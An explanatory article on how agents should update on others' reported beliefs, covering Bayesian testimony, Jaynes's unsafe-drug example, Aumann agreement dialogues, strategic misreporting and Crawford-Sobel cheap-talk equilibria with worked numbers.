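# Credibility and manipulation in learning from the reported beliefs of other agents

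## What another agent's stated belief is worth as evidence

Learning from the reported beliefs of other agents is the problem of how an agent should revise its own opinion when someone else states theirs. Statisticians, economists and philosophers of testimony have worked on it because people learn much of what they know this way, from a doctor's diagnosis, a newspaper's report of a fire, or a forecaster's estimate of a 70 percent chance of rain. But a speaker who wants a particular reaction, and knows how the listener turns words into beliefs, can choose the words that produce it.

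Economists usually study the problem with two parties. The *sender* makes a report, which may be true, slanted or false, and the *receiver* revises its beliefs or acts on it. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives a standard version in which the sender sees the state of the world and picks a message, and the receiver, who sees only the message, makes a decision that affects them both. A *reported belief* is a message that states an opinion or a probability, and it may differ from the belief the sender holds. *Credibility* is how strongly a report should count as evidence, given who sent it and why. *Manipulation* means choosing reports to move the receiver's beliefs toward what serves the sender rather than toward the truth.

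In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each agent does the best it can given what the others do, and the agents' beliefs are consistent with those strategies. In equilibrium, a receiver knows how the sender tends to choose its messages, though not what the sender knows, and draws the right inference from each message. A *naive receiver* instead updates as if every report were honest and unselected.

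### Bayes' rule for a report

Suppose a sender announces that some claim H is true, and write r for the fact that the sender made this announcement. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, takes its simplest form in odds, where a probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 9 to 1:

$$\frac{P(H\mid r)}{P(\neg H\mid r)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(r\mid H)}{P(r\mid \neg H)}$$

The left side is the receiver's odds on the claim after the report, and the first fraction on the right is its odds before. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, contains everything the report contributes. It is how likely the sender was to say this if the claim were true, divided by how likely the sender was to say it if the claim were false. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020), which compares philosophers' models of testimony, treats these two likelihoods as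 defining a report's evidential value.

If a sender is equally likely to make a report whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver should not change its belief, however confident the sender sounds. A receiver who hears "80 percent" therefore need not move to 80 percent, or even toward it, since the sender may say "80 percent" about everything. If the sender says it three times as often about claims that turn out true as about claims that turn out false, the receiver should triple its odds, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75. When a sender chooses which true findings to report, the receiver should base the ratio on how likely the finding was to reach it, not just on how likely the finding was to turn up.

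So the literal meaning of a report matters less than one might expect. Sobel separates lying from deception on roughly these grounds. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so knowing what the words mean and what the speaker thinks is enough to identify one. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have, so deception depends on the audience. Letters of recommendation that overstate every candidate's abilities contain lies, but a reader who correctly discounts the exaggeration still forms accurate beliefs.

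### Mr N and the unsafe drug

The best-known worked example is from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), and the essay *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* quotes the passage. Mr N declares on television that a commonly used drug is unsafe. Of three viewers, A and C had thought the drug very probably safe, and B had thought it very probably unsafe. All three agree that if the drug were unsafe, Mr N would say so with probability 1, but they disagree about what he would do if it were safe.

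| Viewer | Prior that the drug is safe | Chance Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Odds on "safe", before and after | Posterior that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9, then 0.09 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.111, then 0.033 | 0.032 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.99 | 9, then 8.91 | 0.899 |

Since the chance of an alarm about an unsafe drug is 1 for everybody, the number in the third column is itself the likelihood ratio, and each viewer just multiplies the odds by it. A trusts Mr N and all but reverses position. B thinks him erratic, too quick to accept bad news, and becomes somewhat surer of what B believed already. C takes him for a rascal who would raise the alarm whatever the facts, and goes on using the drug. Jaynes also gave the shifts in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which makes them easy to compare: 20 for A, a little over 5 for B, and about 0.04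 for C. (The quoted passage has 0.005 for C, which looks like a slip.)

A and C started with the same opinion of the drug, heard the same words, reasoned without error, and ended at 0.083 and 0.899. They differed only in their view of Mr N. A and B started far apart and ended close together. XYZ Homework's textbook *Statistical Inference for Everyone* points out that the viewers learned only that someone claims the drug is unsafe, not that it is unsafe. All three viewers agree about whether Mr N would call the drug unsafe if it were, but they disagree about whether he would do so even if it were safe.

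Jaynes used this to explain why public argument so often drives people apart. In pages reproduced in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009), he contrasted experimental science, where colleagues trust one another and a reported result shifts everyone's beliefs in the same direction, with politics, where listeners expect nearly every source to slant its reports. He also wrote that a claim has the opposite of its intended effect if the listener's prior probability for the claim is lower than the prior probability of deception.

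A reader commenting under the post objected to that last step, arguing that even a deceitful opponent is at least slightly more likely to assert something when it is true, so the assertion should never lower its probability. This follows from the odds formula whenever the premise holds. Jaynes's own illustration was a report that a Mrs Stewart had guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, where chance predicts about 7,420. Luck can't explain that, which leaves extrasensory perception (ESP) or a faulty experiment. In *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.0001 percent for ESP and 10 percent for a faulty experiment ends with about 0.001 percent for ESP and nearly 100 percent for a faulty experiment. A more credulous person who starts with 2 percent for ESP and 0.5 percent for a faulty experiment ends with 80 percent for ESP.

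So the sceptic's probability for ESP rose tenfold, but the probability of a bad experiment rose to near certainty, which is presumably what the experimenter would notice in conversation. A report lowers the probability of a claim only if the sender is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Such senders may exist (one of the models that Merdes and colleagues compare allows for a source that systematically lies), but distrust alone does not produce the effect, since C distrusts Mr N almost completely and still moves very slightly toward his view.

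### A half-trusted source

Jaynes's viewers each had a single number ready for how Mr N behaves. More often a receiver has a description of the source, from the source itself or from common knowledge, and some doubt about whether the description is right. The economists Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a rule for this. Let σ be the stated source, meaning the stated probabilities of each message in each state of the world. Let ρ be another source that the receiver suspects may really be producing the messages. The receiver gives the stated source a trust weight τ, between 0 and 1, and updates by Bayes' rule on the mixture. For a claim H and a message s:

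$$\frac{P(H\mid s)}{P(\neg H\mid s)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{\tau\,\sigma(s\mid H)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid H)}{\tau\,\sigma(s\mid \neg H)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid \neg H)}$$

The running example is a text message asking for money. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a family member is in need. The family member would ask with probability 0.9 if in need and 0.1 if not. But the text may come from a scammer, who always asks, and the receiver's trust that it is genuine is 0.6. The probability of receiving the text is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 if the family member is in need and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 if not. The ratio of these is about 2, so the receiver's belief that the family member is in need rises to about 0.67. With complete trust, the ratio would be 9 and the belief would rise to 0.9.

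Suppose instead that the text appears to come from an acquaintance who would rarely ask for help, with probability 0.09 if in need and 0.01 if not. These likelihoods are a tenth of the earlier ones, but their ratio is still 9, so a fully trusting receiver would again go to 0.9. The half-trusting receiver computes likelihoods of 0.454 and 0.406 and ends at about 0.53, barely above the prior, because a message the acquaintance would rarely send is mostly evidence that the scammer wrote it.

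Noor and Yang show what happens to that evidence by rewriting the rule as a weighted average of two posteriors, the one the receiver would hold if certain that the message came from the stated source and the one it would hold if certain that it came from the suspected source. In this example, the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.5, since a scammer always asks and the request therefore gives no information about need. The weight on 0.9 is the receiver's trust *after* reading the message, which drops from 0.6 to 0.43 for the family member and to 0.07 for the acquaintance.

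If the suspected source always sends the message in question, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − τ), however strong the stated evidence. With trust at 0.6 the ceiling is 2.5, so an even prior can rise no higher than about 0.71. A sender who wants to be more persuasive than that has to raise the trust weight, because improving the message won't help. A message the suspected source never sends counts in full. If no message comes from the phone, the receiver can rule out this scammer, and the probability of need falls to 0.1, as it would with complete trust.

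Noor and Yang derive the rule by dropping one of the conditions that together characterise ordinary Bayesian updating on the stated source. The condition, which they call Homogeneity and identify with complete trust, requires that scaling all of a message's likelihoods by the same factor should change nothing. They prove that an agent who drops only this condition must behave as if it had some trust weight and some suspected source. An older model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, which Merdes and colleagues analyse, has the same structure, with a stated source that never errs and a suspected one that answers at random. Complete trust also seems to be rare in practice. In an experiment by Hu (2026), which Noor and Yang cite, 95 percent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the source.

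The rule holds τ and ρ fixed while the stated source varies, so it ignores the sender's freedom to adapt. A strategic sender who wants to raise belief in H will always send whichever message favours H. If the stated meanings of two messages were swapped, the sender would switch messages, and no single ρ would describe both situations. The stated source can also be a clue to how far the sender should be trusted, since someone who claims implausibly precise information may deserve less trust. Noor and Yang acknowledge both points and restrict their result to ranges of stated sources over which neither problem arises.

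### The argument that a tamperer cannot win

If receivers can discount like this, those who reason well might also be guaranteed to do no worse than if they ignored the evidence. A commenter called cousin_it proposes such a guarantee in the online discussion *Circular belief updating*. A Bayesian tries to form accurate beliefs about some question using evidence that a tamperer can alter. A proper scoring rule measures the Bayesian's success by paying for forecasts so that stating one's real probability gives the highest expected payment. According to cousin_it, in any equilibrium the Bayesian's expected score, calculated from the Bayesian's own prior, is at least as high as the score from ignoring the evidence.

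The Bayesian can always ignore the evidence and announce the prior, which earns the same expected score whatever the tamperer does. In equilibrium the Bayesian plays a best response, so its expected score is at least as high as it would get by announcing the prior.

Another participant replied that this depends on the Bayesian knowing about the tamperer. A Bayesian who knows will distrust the evidence and stay at the prior, while one who doesn't know can be manipulated. The response was that "equilibrium" already covers this. If a tamperer is present only with some probability, and the receiver's beliefs include that probability, the same argument holds and the receiver will generally update somewhat. That is correct, but so is the objection, because the guarantee holds only for receivers with correct beliefs about tampering, not for naive ones.

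We can calculate the size of the gap for an example with an even prior, an honest signal that is right nine times in ten, and a tamperer who always sends the favourable message. We score each receiver by squared error, the squared distance between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

| Chance that a tamperer controls the message | Ignoring the message | Naive receiver | Aware receiver |
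|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The aware receiver knows the chance of tampering (left-hand column) and what the tamperer sends, and never does worse than 0.25. The naive receiver gains from listening when the chance of tampering is below one half, breaks even at one half, and would do better to ignore the messages above that. The proof uses only the receiver's half of equilibrium, which is that it has correct beliefs about how the messages arise and responds optimally to them, so the tamperer need not play especially well.

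cousin_it summed the result up by saying that "you cannot deliberately lead a Bayesian away from the truth", and this is too strong. The guarantee concerns an average. Consider a receiver who correctly puts the chance of a tamperer at 10 percent. Its expected error is about 0.12, much better than ignoring the message. But in the one case in ten where the tamperer is really there, its expected error is about 0.36, and in those cases the tamperer has led it astray, deliberately and with success. The receiver accepts this as the price of listening the other nine times.

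Sobel makes the same point about equilibrium in general. In one of his examples there are two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1 and randomizes between A and B in state 0. If the states are equally likely and the sender chooses between A and B with equal probability in state 0, a receiver who hears B rightly puts two thirds on state 1. When the state is 0, this correct reasoning has moved the receiver away from the truth, and the message is deceptive by Sobel's definition because A would have revealed the state. In Sobel's framework, a receiver whose beliefs do not respond to messages cannot be deceived, and cousin_it's proof relies on the same fact.

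The average is also calculated from the receiver's own beliefs about tampering. If the receiver in the 10 percent example is wrong and the tamperer is present every time, its expected error is 0.36, and it would have done better to ignore everything it was told. Knowing that tampering is possible therefore protects a receiver only to the extent that its estimates of how often tampering happens and how the tamperer behaves are about right.

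The guarantee also does not preserve the value of the evidence. In the bottom row of the table, the aware receiver scores 0.25, whereas an honest signal would have lowered its score to 0.09. A tamperer who only wants to keep the receiver ignorant succeeds, because the receiver defends itself by giving the message no weight.

The tamperer must also be able to alter only the evidence, not the observer's mind. *Circular belief updating* distinguishes a sorcerer who rearranges a deck of cards before the observer sees it from one who reaches into the observer's mind. One participant suggests making the observer forget a piece of evidence but keep the belief it led to, then showing the same evidence again. The observer follows Bayes' rule but counts the evidence twice. With a likelihood ratio of 9, the observer moves from an even prior to 0.99 instead of the correct 0.9. Rebuilding beliefs from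 the original prior and the remembered evidence would correct the error, provided the observer still has that prior.

Within those limits, a report's value as evidence depends on how the receiver estimates the sender's reliability. Merdes and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The receiver can compare past reports with what actually happened, as doctors can with a pregnancy test, since it eventually becomes clear whether the patient was pregnant. Where no such record exists, the receiver can only check reports against what it already believes, and trust the sender more when they agree. Mr C, who thinks the drug is safe, would then trust Mr N less for raising an alarm about it, even if the alarm were correct.

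## Two agents who tell each other their probabilities

Reports are easiest to learn from when they come from an agent who is honest, reasons perfectly and knows that the listener also reasons perfectly. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two such agents started from a common prior, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

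A *common prior* means that the agents assigned the same probabilities to the possible states of the world before either learned anything private. *Common knowledge* means that each agent knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) points out that the theorem also assumes a true state of the world that the agents do not change by investigating it.

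Pawlowitsch (2020), in the lecture slides *Further Topics in Statistics*, breaks the short proof into three steps. Call the agents Alice and Bob. Each learns only which of several groups of states contains the true one, and each knows what the other's groups are. Let M be the smallest set of states that is commonly known to contain the true one. If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for the claim is q, then every one of her groups inside M must lead her to q. If one led her to a different number, that number would still be possible at some level of "he knows that she knows". Her groups inside M do not overlap and together they fill M, so the claim's probability given M is an average of her probabilities in those groups, and is therefore also q. The same reasoning applies to Bob's probability, so both agents' probabilities equal the claim's probability given M.

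Neither agent needs to know what kind of evidence the other has.

### How the dialogue reaches agreement

Aumann's theorem applies to agents whose probabilities are already common knowledge, but it doesn't explain how they become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis gave an explanation in 1982 and restate it in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). Alice announces her probability, Bob revises his and announces it, Alice revises hers, and so on. Each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced a different number. With finitely many states, the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. The two probabilities are then common knowledge and therefore equal.

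Pawlowitsch works through an example that goes back to Aumann. There are nine equally likely states, a to i, and the claim is true in a, e and i. Alice learns which of the groups {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {g, h, i} contains the true state. Bob's groups are {a, b, c, d}, {e, f, g, h} and {i}. The true state is a.

| Turn | Announcement | States it rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: 1/3 | none | all three of her groups give 1/3 |
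| 2 | Bob: 1/4 | i | in i he would have said 1 |
| 3 | Alice: 1/3 | g, h | with i gone, she would have said 0 there |
| 4 | Bob: 1/4 | e, f | with g and h gone, he would have said 1/2 there |
| 5 | Alice: 1/3 | d | with e and f gone, she would have said 0 there |
| 6 | Bob: 1/3 | none | only a, b and c remain |

The two agents keep repeating their probabilities until Bob switches to the other agent's. Each report from turn 2 to turn 5 still carries information, because the speaker would have said something else in some state that was still possible. Each agent works out what the other must have seen to report that number, rather than bargaining or averaging their probabilities.

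### A false report

A smaller example shows what happens when one agent lies. Alice and Bob each start with a prior of 0.5 for some claim and get an independent private signal, "yes" or "no", that is right 80 percent of the time. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and a "no" divides them by 4, so an agent who has seen only its own signal must assign the claim a probability of 0.8 or 0.2.

Suppose both saw "yes". Alice says 0.8, which only a "yes" could have produced, so Bob can update as if he had seen her signal himself. His odds rise from 4 to 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 16/17 (about 0.94). When he announces it, Alice works out that he saw "yes" too and moves to the same probability. Averaging their initial probabilities would have left them both at 0.8.

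Now suppose Alice saw "no" but still says 0.8. Bob, who saw "yes", moves to 16/17 (about 0.94) as before. The pooled evidence is one "yes" and one "no", which cancel out and support 0.5. Alice can infer from Bob's reply that he saw "yes", so she privately arrives at 0.5, but to hide her lie she has to announce 16/17 too. Their announced probabilities then agree even though Alice lied, so agreement at the end of a dialogue is no evidence that the agents were honest.

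Alice can't raise Bob's probability further by saying 0.95, because no single signal produces that number. Bob would know that she was not reporting honestly, or that he was wrong about what she could observe, though he still wouldn't know which signal she had. An undetected lie has to be a number that an honest speaker might have given. Here, she can only make a "no" look like a "yes", which leaves Bob's odds 16 times higher than they should be.

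If Bob knows that Alice always wants his belief to be high, he should ignore her. She will say 0.8 whatever she saw, so the likelihood ratio of her report is 1, and he should stay at the 0.8 that his own signal supports. Bob's expected squared error is 0.16 if he uses only his own signal. It would fall to about 0.12 if Alice were honest and he believed her, and rise to about 0.21 if she always said 0.8 and he believed her. By ignoring her, Bob avoids the largest error but, as in the tamperer argument, also loses whatever she knew. Paying Alice for the accuracy of her stated probability would be another way to get her to say 0.2 when her signal supports it.

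Bob catches the 0.95 only because he knows which signals Alice could have had. Someone who has only the transcript can rarely detect a false announcement, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of an honest dialogue between two Bayesians with a common prior. The only restriction is that if an agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, since certainty amounts to claiming a proof. Otherwise, an agent can be 99.9999 percent sure of something on one turn and 99.9999 percent sure of the opposite on its next.

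They construct the dialogue backwards from the final agreed number. For each earlier announcement, they add states that make the speaker give the required number whatever she has learned, so her announcement reveals nothing. In the added states, the next speaker would be certain that the event is true or certain that it is false. When he announces anything except 0 or 1, both agents can rule those states out, and the dialogue continues as already built. In one of their examples, the agents agree on 1/4 for four announcements and then jump to 3/4. In another, one speaker says 3/4 every time while the other keeps answering 1/4 and finally switches to 3/4. The numbers alone don't show whether the first speaker is a *stubborn agent*, who would keep to the stated opinion whatever anyone said, or an expert who already knows everything relevant that the other could contribute.

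### When honest reports hide the truth

Honest agents can also agree on a number that is far less informative than what they jointly know. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and discuss whether the two coins match. Each reports a probability of 1/2, so they agree immediately and neither learns anything. They would know the answer if they showed each other their coins. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves more generally that in some decision problems where perfect play would earn nearly the maximum payoff, agents who exchange opinions until they agree do far worse, however long they take. The possible loss grows with a measure of the problem's complexity, so on simple problems agreement guarantees a reasonable decision.

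Who speaks first can matter too. Polemarchakis (2016) gives an example in *Rational Dialogs*, and Pawlowitsch adapts it to eleven equally likely states. Alice learns the true state's row, Bob learns its column, and the true state is in the top left cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Alice's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 states, claim true | 2 states, claim false | 2 states, claim false | 1/3 |
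| Row 2 | 2 states, claim false | 2 states, claim true | 1 state, claim true | 3/5 |
| Bob's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | |

If Alice starts, she says 1/3, which reveals her row. Bob knows his column, so he becomes certain that the claim is true and says so. If Bob starts, he says 1/2, which rules out only the third column. Alice's probability is now 1/2, as it would be in either row, so her reply tells Bob nothing and they both keep saying 1/2. An agent who controls the order of speaking can therefore keep the agents from learning the truth without anyone saying anything false. Polemarchakis adds that a public announcement can have the same effect even if both agents already know its content, because the announcement makes that content common knowledge and can leave them with nothing more to reveal.

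Agents with opposed interests have an obvious motive to misreport. *Strategic manipulation in Bayesian dialogues* (Pawlowitsch, 2021) shows that agents with shared interests can also have a motive to misreport, because a false report sometimes helps reveal the truth. The eleven-state table can illustrate this, although the lecture slides use it only to show the effect of order.

Suppose Bob has to speak first, and he says 1/3 instead of 1/2, as if he were in the third column. Alice believes him, so in row 1 she would conclude that the claim is false and say 0, and in row 2 she would conclude that it is true and say 1. She says 0, which tells Bob that she is in row 1. Since he knows his real column, he now knows that the claim is true.

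Alice, meanwhile, is now certain of the wrong answer. If Bob then announces 1, she can't reconcile it with an honest first report. She will learn the truth only if she is willing to conclude that his first report was false, and she can then infer the answer from his certainty. So the misreport helps both of them only if Bob has another turn, wants to correct her, and can still be believed after admitting to a false report. If Bob cared only about his own beliefs, he could leave her in error by stopping after her reply, since he would already have learned the truth.

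### Conversations with rules fixed in advance

Some of these problems go away with *commitment*, where a sender binds itself in advance to a rule for how its reports will depend on the facts. *Bayesian Conversations* (Paes Leme, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studies two-way talk under this assumption. A designer, such as an online platform, proposes a protocol that fixes how each message depends on the speaker's private information and on what the two have said so far. The agents may decline, but if they join they must follow the protocol to the end. Only Alice acts afterwards, so information can't hurt her. Bob needs a guarantee that, once the conversation is over, he will never expect to do worse than if they had not talked.

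Their example is a job interview. Alice, the employer, is equally likely to want programming skill or communication skill. Bob, the candidate, is good at programming with probability 0.6 and good at communication otherwise, and he gets a payoff of 2 if hired. If Alice wants a programmer, she gains 10 from hiring one and loses 10 from hiring a communicator. If she wants a communicator, she gains 1 from hiring one and loses 1 from hiring a programmer. Without any talk, Alice hires Bob only if she wants a programmer, and Alice and Bob's combined expected payoff is 2.

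If Bob reveals his skill, each employer hires the candidate who suits her. Either type of candidate still has an even chance of a job, so Bob doesn't regret revealing his skill, and the combined payoff rises to 21/5. Paes Leme and colleagues show that no conversation does better, however many messages it has. But a trusted mediator who hears both sides privately and then issues one public signal can raise the payoff to 22/5.

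The mediator gets the extra 1/5 by sometimes misdescribing Bob. It tells an employer who wants programmers exactly what Bob's skill is. To an employer who wants communicators, it describes some programmers as good communicators, and the total of 22/5 implies that it does so for two programmers in three. A candidate described this way is equally likely to be either type, so the employer is just willing to hire. Each extra hire lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the candidate's by 2, so the total rises. But her expected gain falls to zero, from 0.4 when Bob told her the truth.

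Bob can't copy this in conversation because, unlike with the mediator's signal, he would first have to learn which employer he faces. A good communicator who found out that the employer wanted programmers would know he had no chance of the job and would regret having talked.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that when both agents have two types and Alice has two actions, the agents either can reach the best result within six messages, after which more talk doesn't help, or can only get closer to it as the conversation lengthens, without ever reaching it. All of these results assume an honest mediator and binding protocols. They show what agents could achieve by talking if nobody could lie, but not whether agents would be honest without those protocols.

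### Whether lasting disagreement shows bad faith

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004) notes that people often disagree, and that talking often makes it worse, even when they respect each other's intelligence and honesty. This is hard to reconcile with Aumann's theorem if people are anything like Bayesians. Aaronson first suspected that agreement might take too long, but found that the probabilities of two honest agents with a common prior will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, the agents need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, however much they know.

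The proof follows the average squared size of the agents' estimates. Let x be the probability Alice has just announced and y the one Bob holds after hearing it. Since Bob now knows her number as well as his own evidence,

$$E[y^2]=E[x^2]+E[(y-x)^2]$$

While the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε², so each message raises the average square by at least that much. The average square can't exceed 1, so they can differ this much for at most 1/(δε²) messages. A bound of the same order holds if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low". The calculations are a more serious obstacle than the number of messages. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate the dialogue. The computation this takes doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and he calls the procedure impractical.

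He also shows how strange such a dialogue would seem. Bob says there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice answers that she thinks it is 90 percent. If Alice satisfies the theorem's assumptions, she should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90 percent on average, whereas most people in her place would be pleased if he moved to 15 percent.

Davis argues in the essay *disagreement comes from the dark world* that this makes ordinary argument bizarre. There is only one reality, so two people who reason well and honestly report their beliefs about it should converge. If they keep disagreeing, at least one of them is being dishonest or doesn't trust the other. Aaronson presents an argument, which he credits in part to Cowen and Hanson, against the natural reply that people have different priors. If something in Alice's upbringing gave her a different prior from Bob's,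 then they had the same prior before it happened, and the apparent difference in priors is really a difference in evidence. Traced back far enough, the difference would have to be in their genes, and Alice might wonder why she should trust an opinion she wouldn't hold if her genes were different.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, however, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that making people's honest probabilities common knowledge can be hard. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also treats a common prior as an added assumption that a general theory of agreement need not make. Aaronson himself lists many ordinary reasons for disagreement, such as self-serving bias, misunderstood evidence and arguing for sport, and only some of them involve bad faith.

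In the two-signal example, the agents can disagree permanently even if neither lies. Suppose both see "yes" and report honestly, but Bob's prior is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and both know this. They trust each other completely and learn each other's signals, yet Bob ends at 0.8 and the other agent at 0.94. The argument about upbringing may give Bob a reason to doubt his prior, but it doesn't make him dishonest or distrustful.

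Suppose instead that they share the prior of 0.5, but Bob thinks there is an even chance that Alice pushes every number up. Her honest 0.8 then gives him a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which together with his own signal takes him to 6/7, about 0.86. Alice works out his signal from this and announces 16/17. A liar would have announced the same number, so Bob stays at 6/7. They still disagree, although both are honest and both follow Bayes' rule, and exchanging more numbers will not help, because Alice's real probability never becomes common knowledge.

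So Davis is right about perfect reasoners with a common prior and enough time to talk, but the conclusion doesn't carry over to people, who may have different priors and certainly make mistakes. If Bob wants to know why he and Alice still disagree, he would do better to ask for her evidence than to ask for her probability again. If she can prove that her signal was "yes", the Bob who distrusted her moves immediately to 0.94, while the Bob with the lower prior stays at 0.8.

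## An adviser whose bias is known

Bob should ignore an Alice who wants his belief to be high whatever the facts, but most advisers' preferences depend partly on the facts. A department head who asks a finance director for money usually wants somewhat more than the department needs, and wants a bigger budget when the need is bigger. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey when the receiver knows the direction and size of the bias.

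They assumed *cheap talk*, meaning that messages have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, are not binding, and cannot be checked. The adviser faces no penalty for lying, so a message matters only through what the receiver concludes from it.

In the standard example, the state of the world θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Here, θ is the department's real need in millions. The adviser knows θ and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a budget a. The receiver loses (a − θ)² and the adviser loses (a − θ − b)², so the receiver wants the budget to equal the need and the adviser wants it to exceed the need by b. Both know b, which is 0.05 (a padding of 50,000) unless stated otherwise.

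### Why exact figures fail and ranges survive

If the receiver took every figure at face value, a department that needs 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly what it wants. A receiver who expects this can subtract 0.05, but then the department will report 0.50. Whatever the receiver subtracts, the department does best by adding 0.05 more, so any discount is too small for the reports it leads to.

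Exact reports are hard to trust when the adviser can gain by shading the truth slightly. Wolitzky (2024) shows this in *Lecture 4*, slides for an MIT game theory course, with a department whose need can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the bias is 3/16, a department that needs nothing misses its ideal by 3/16 when it tells the truth and by only 1/16 when it claims 1/4, so it lies. If the bias were below 1/8, claiming 1/4 would overshoot the ideal by more than telling the truth would fall short, and the receiver could believe exact figures.

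When the need can be any number, vague messages create the same kind of gap. Given any two budgets it can obtain in equilibrium, the adviser prefers the one closer to θ + b, so it finds the two equally good at only one level of need. It wants the lower budget when the need is below that level and the higher one when the need is above it. The needs that lead to any given budget therefore form an unbroken range, and the adviser's message reveals only which range contains the true need.

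There can be only finitely many ranges, because the budgets granted for neighbouring ranges must be at least 2b apart. At the need where the adviser is indifferent between two such budgets, the adviser's ideal lies halfway between them. The receiver grants the lower budget only for needs below that point, so the lower budget can't be above that need. The adviser's ideal is b above the need, so the lower budget is at least b below the ideal and the higher budget is at least b above it.

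### Where the boundaries fall

Call the boundaries a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. A receiver who knows only that the need lies between two boundaries picks the midpoint. At boundary aₙ, the adviser's ideal, aₙ + b, must be equally far from the midpoints on either side:

$$a_n+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{n-1}+a_n}{2}+\frac{a_n+a_{n+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$a_{n+1}-a_n=(a_n-a_{n-1})+4b$$

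so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the first has width w, the widths of all N ranges add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The first range has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, which determines the widths of the other two.

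| Need | Width of range | Budget granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A department that needs exactly 0.467 wants 0.517, which is about 0.217 from both 0.300 and 0.733, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The lower ranges are narrower because a claim of small need goes against the adviser's interest, so the receiver can take it more literally.

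The receiver's expected squared error is about 0.016, against 0.083 with no advice. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven ranges. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which means that the adviser conveys nothing. (The original proof that these equilibria exist contained mistakes. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

### Who pays for the bias

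The receiver isn't fooled on average. The three budgets, weighted by how often each occurs, average 0.5, which is the average need and what the receiver would have granted without advice. The adviser's known wish for an extra 0.05 only makes the advice less precise.

Both sides bear that loss. The adviser's expected loss is the receiver's expected squared error plus b², which here totals about 0.018. If the adviser always told the truth and the receiver believed it, the adviser would lose only b², or 0.0025. The adviser would therefore commit in advance to reporting exact figures if it could make that commitment binding. Without a binding commitment, the adviser will want to pad the figure once it knows the need, and the receiver knows this.

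There is also always an equilibrium in which the adviser conveys nothing, which game theorists call babbling. The adviser has no reason to make messages depend on the need if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver is right to ignore messages that don't depend on the need. With b = 0.05 there are thus three equilibria, with one, two or three ranges. The receiver's expected error is 0.083 with one range, 0.023 with two and 0.016 with three. The adviser also prefers three ranges to two, and two to one.

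Crawford and Sobel thought it natural that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, but nothing in the model forces them to. Wolitzky presents a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that supports this choice. A department that needs nothing would like 0.05. It gets 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two ranges, so in both cases it would rather admit that it needs nothing and receive 0. With three ranges it gets 0.067, which it prefers to 0. If the receiver would believe such an admission, which seems reasonable given the direction of the bias, only the three-range equilibrium survives.

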